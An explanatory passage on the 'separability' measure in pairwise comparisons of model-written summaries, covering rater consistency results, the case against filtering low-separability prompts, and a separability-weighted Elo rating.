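In a test of the separability measure, raters compared five different pairs of summaries of the same text, each pair containing one summary from each model. On 100 news articles, raters picked the same model in all five pairs only 46 per cent of the time, though random choice would produce that result only about 6 per cent of the time. When separability was 0.2 or lower, raters preferred each model at least once in most sets of five comparisons. At about 0.4, they did so in a minority of sets. AI judges showed a similar pattern.

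This inconsistency differs from noise in repeated judgments because the raters saw new summaries each time. Someone who switched models may have correctly noticed that the other model wrote the better summary in that pair. The study tested only choices, so it does not show whether separability predicts disagreement between scores and choices.

Ghosh and colleagues advise caution about filtering out prompts with low separability, because these can still contain valuable information. The researchers prefer to give such prompts less weight or to sample from every level of separability. In their version of Elo, a system for ranking models by their wins and losses, a comparison with separability of 0.7 moves the ratings 3.7 times as much as one with 0.2.

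Filtering would also make scores and choices appear to agree more without explaining why they had disagreed. The evaluability hypothesis predicts reversals between fairly well-matched answers, so discarding close pairs could remove the real effect along with the noise. Similarly worded answers can differ in quality. Two models might give almost identical advice about a medicine but consistently recommend different doses. Their separability would be close to zero, and a developer who dropped the prompt would lose a comparison that could prevent serious harm.
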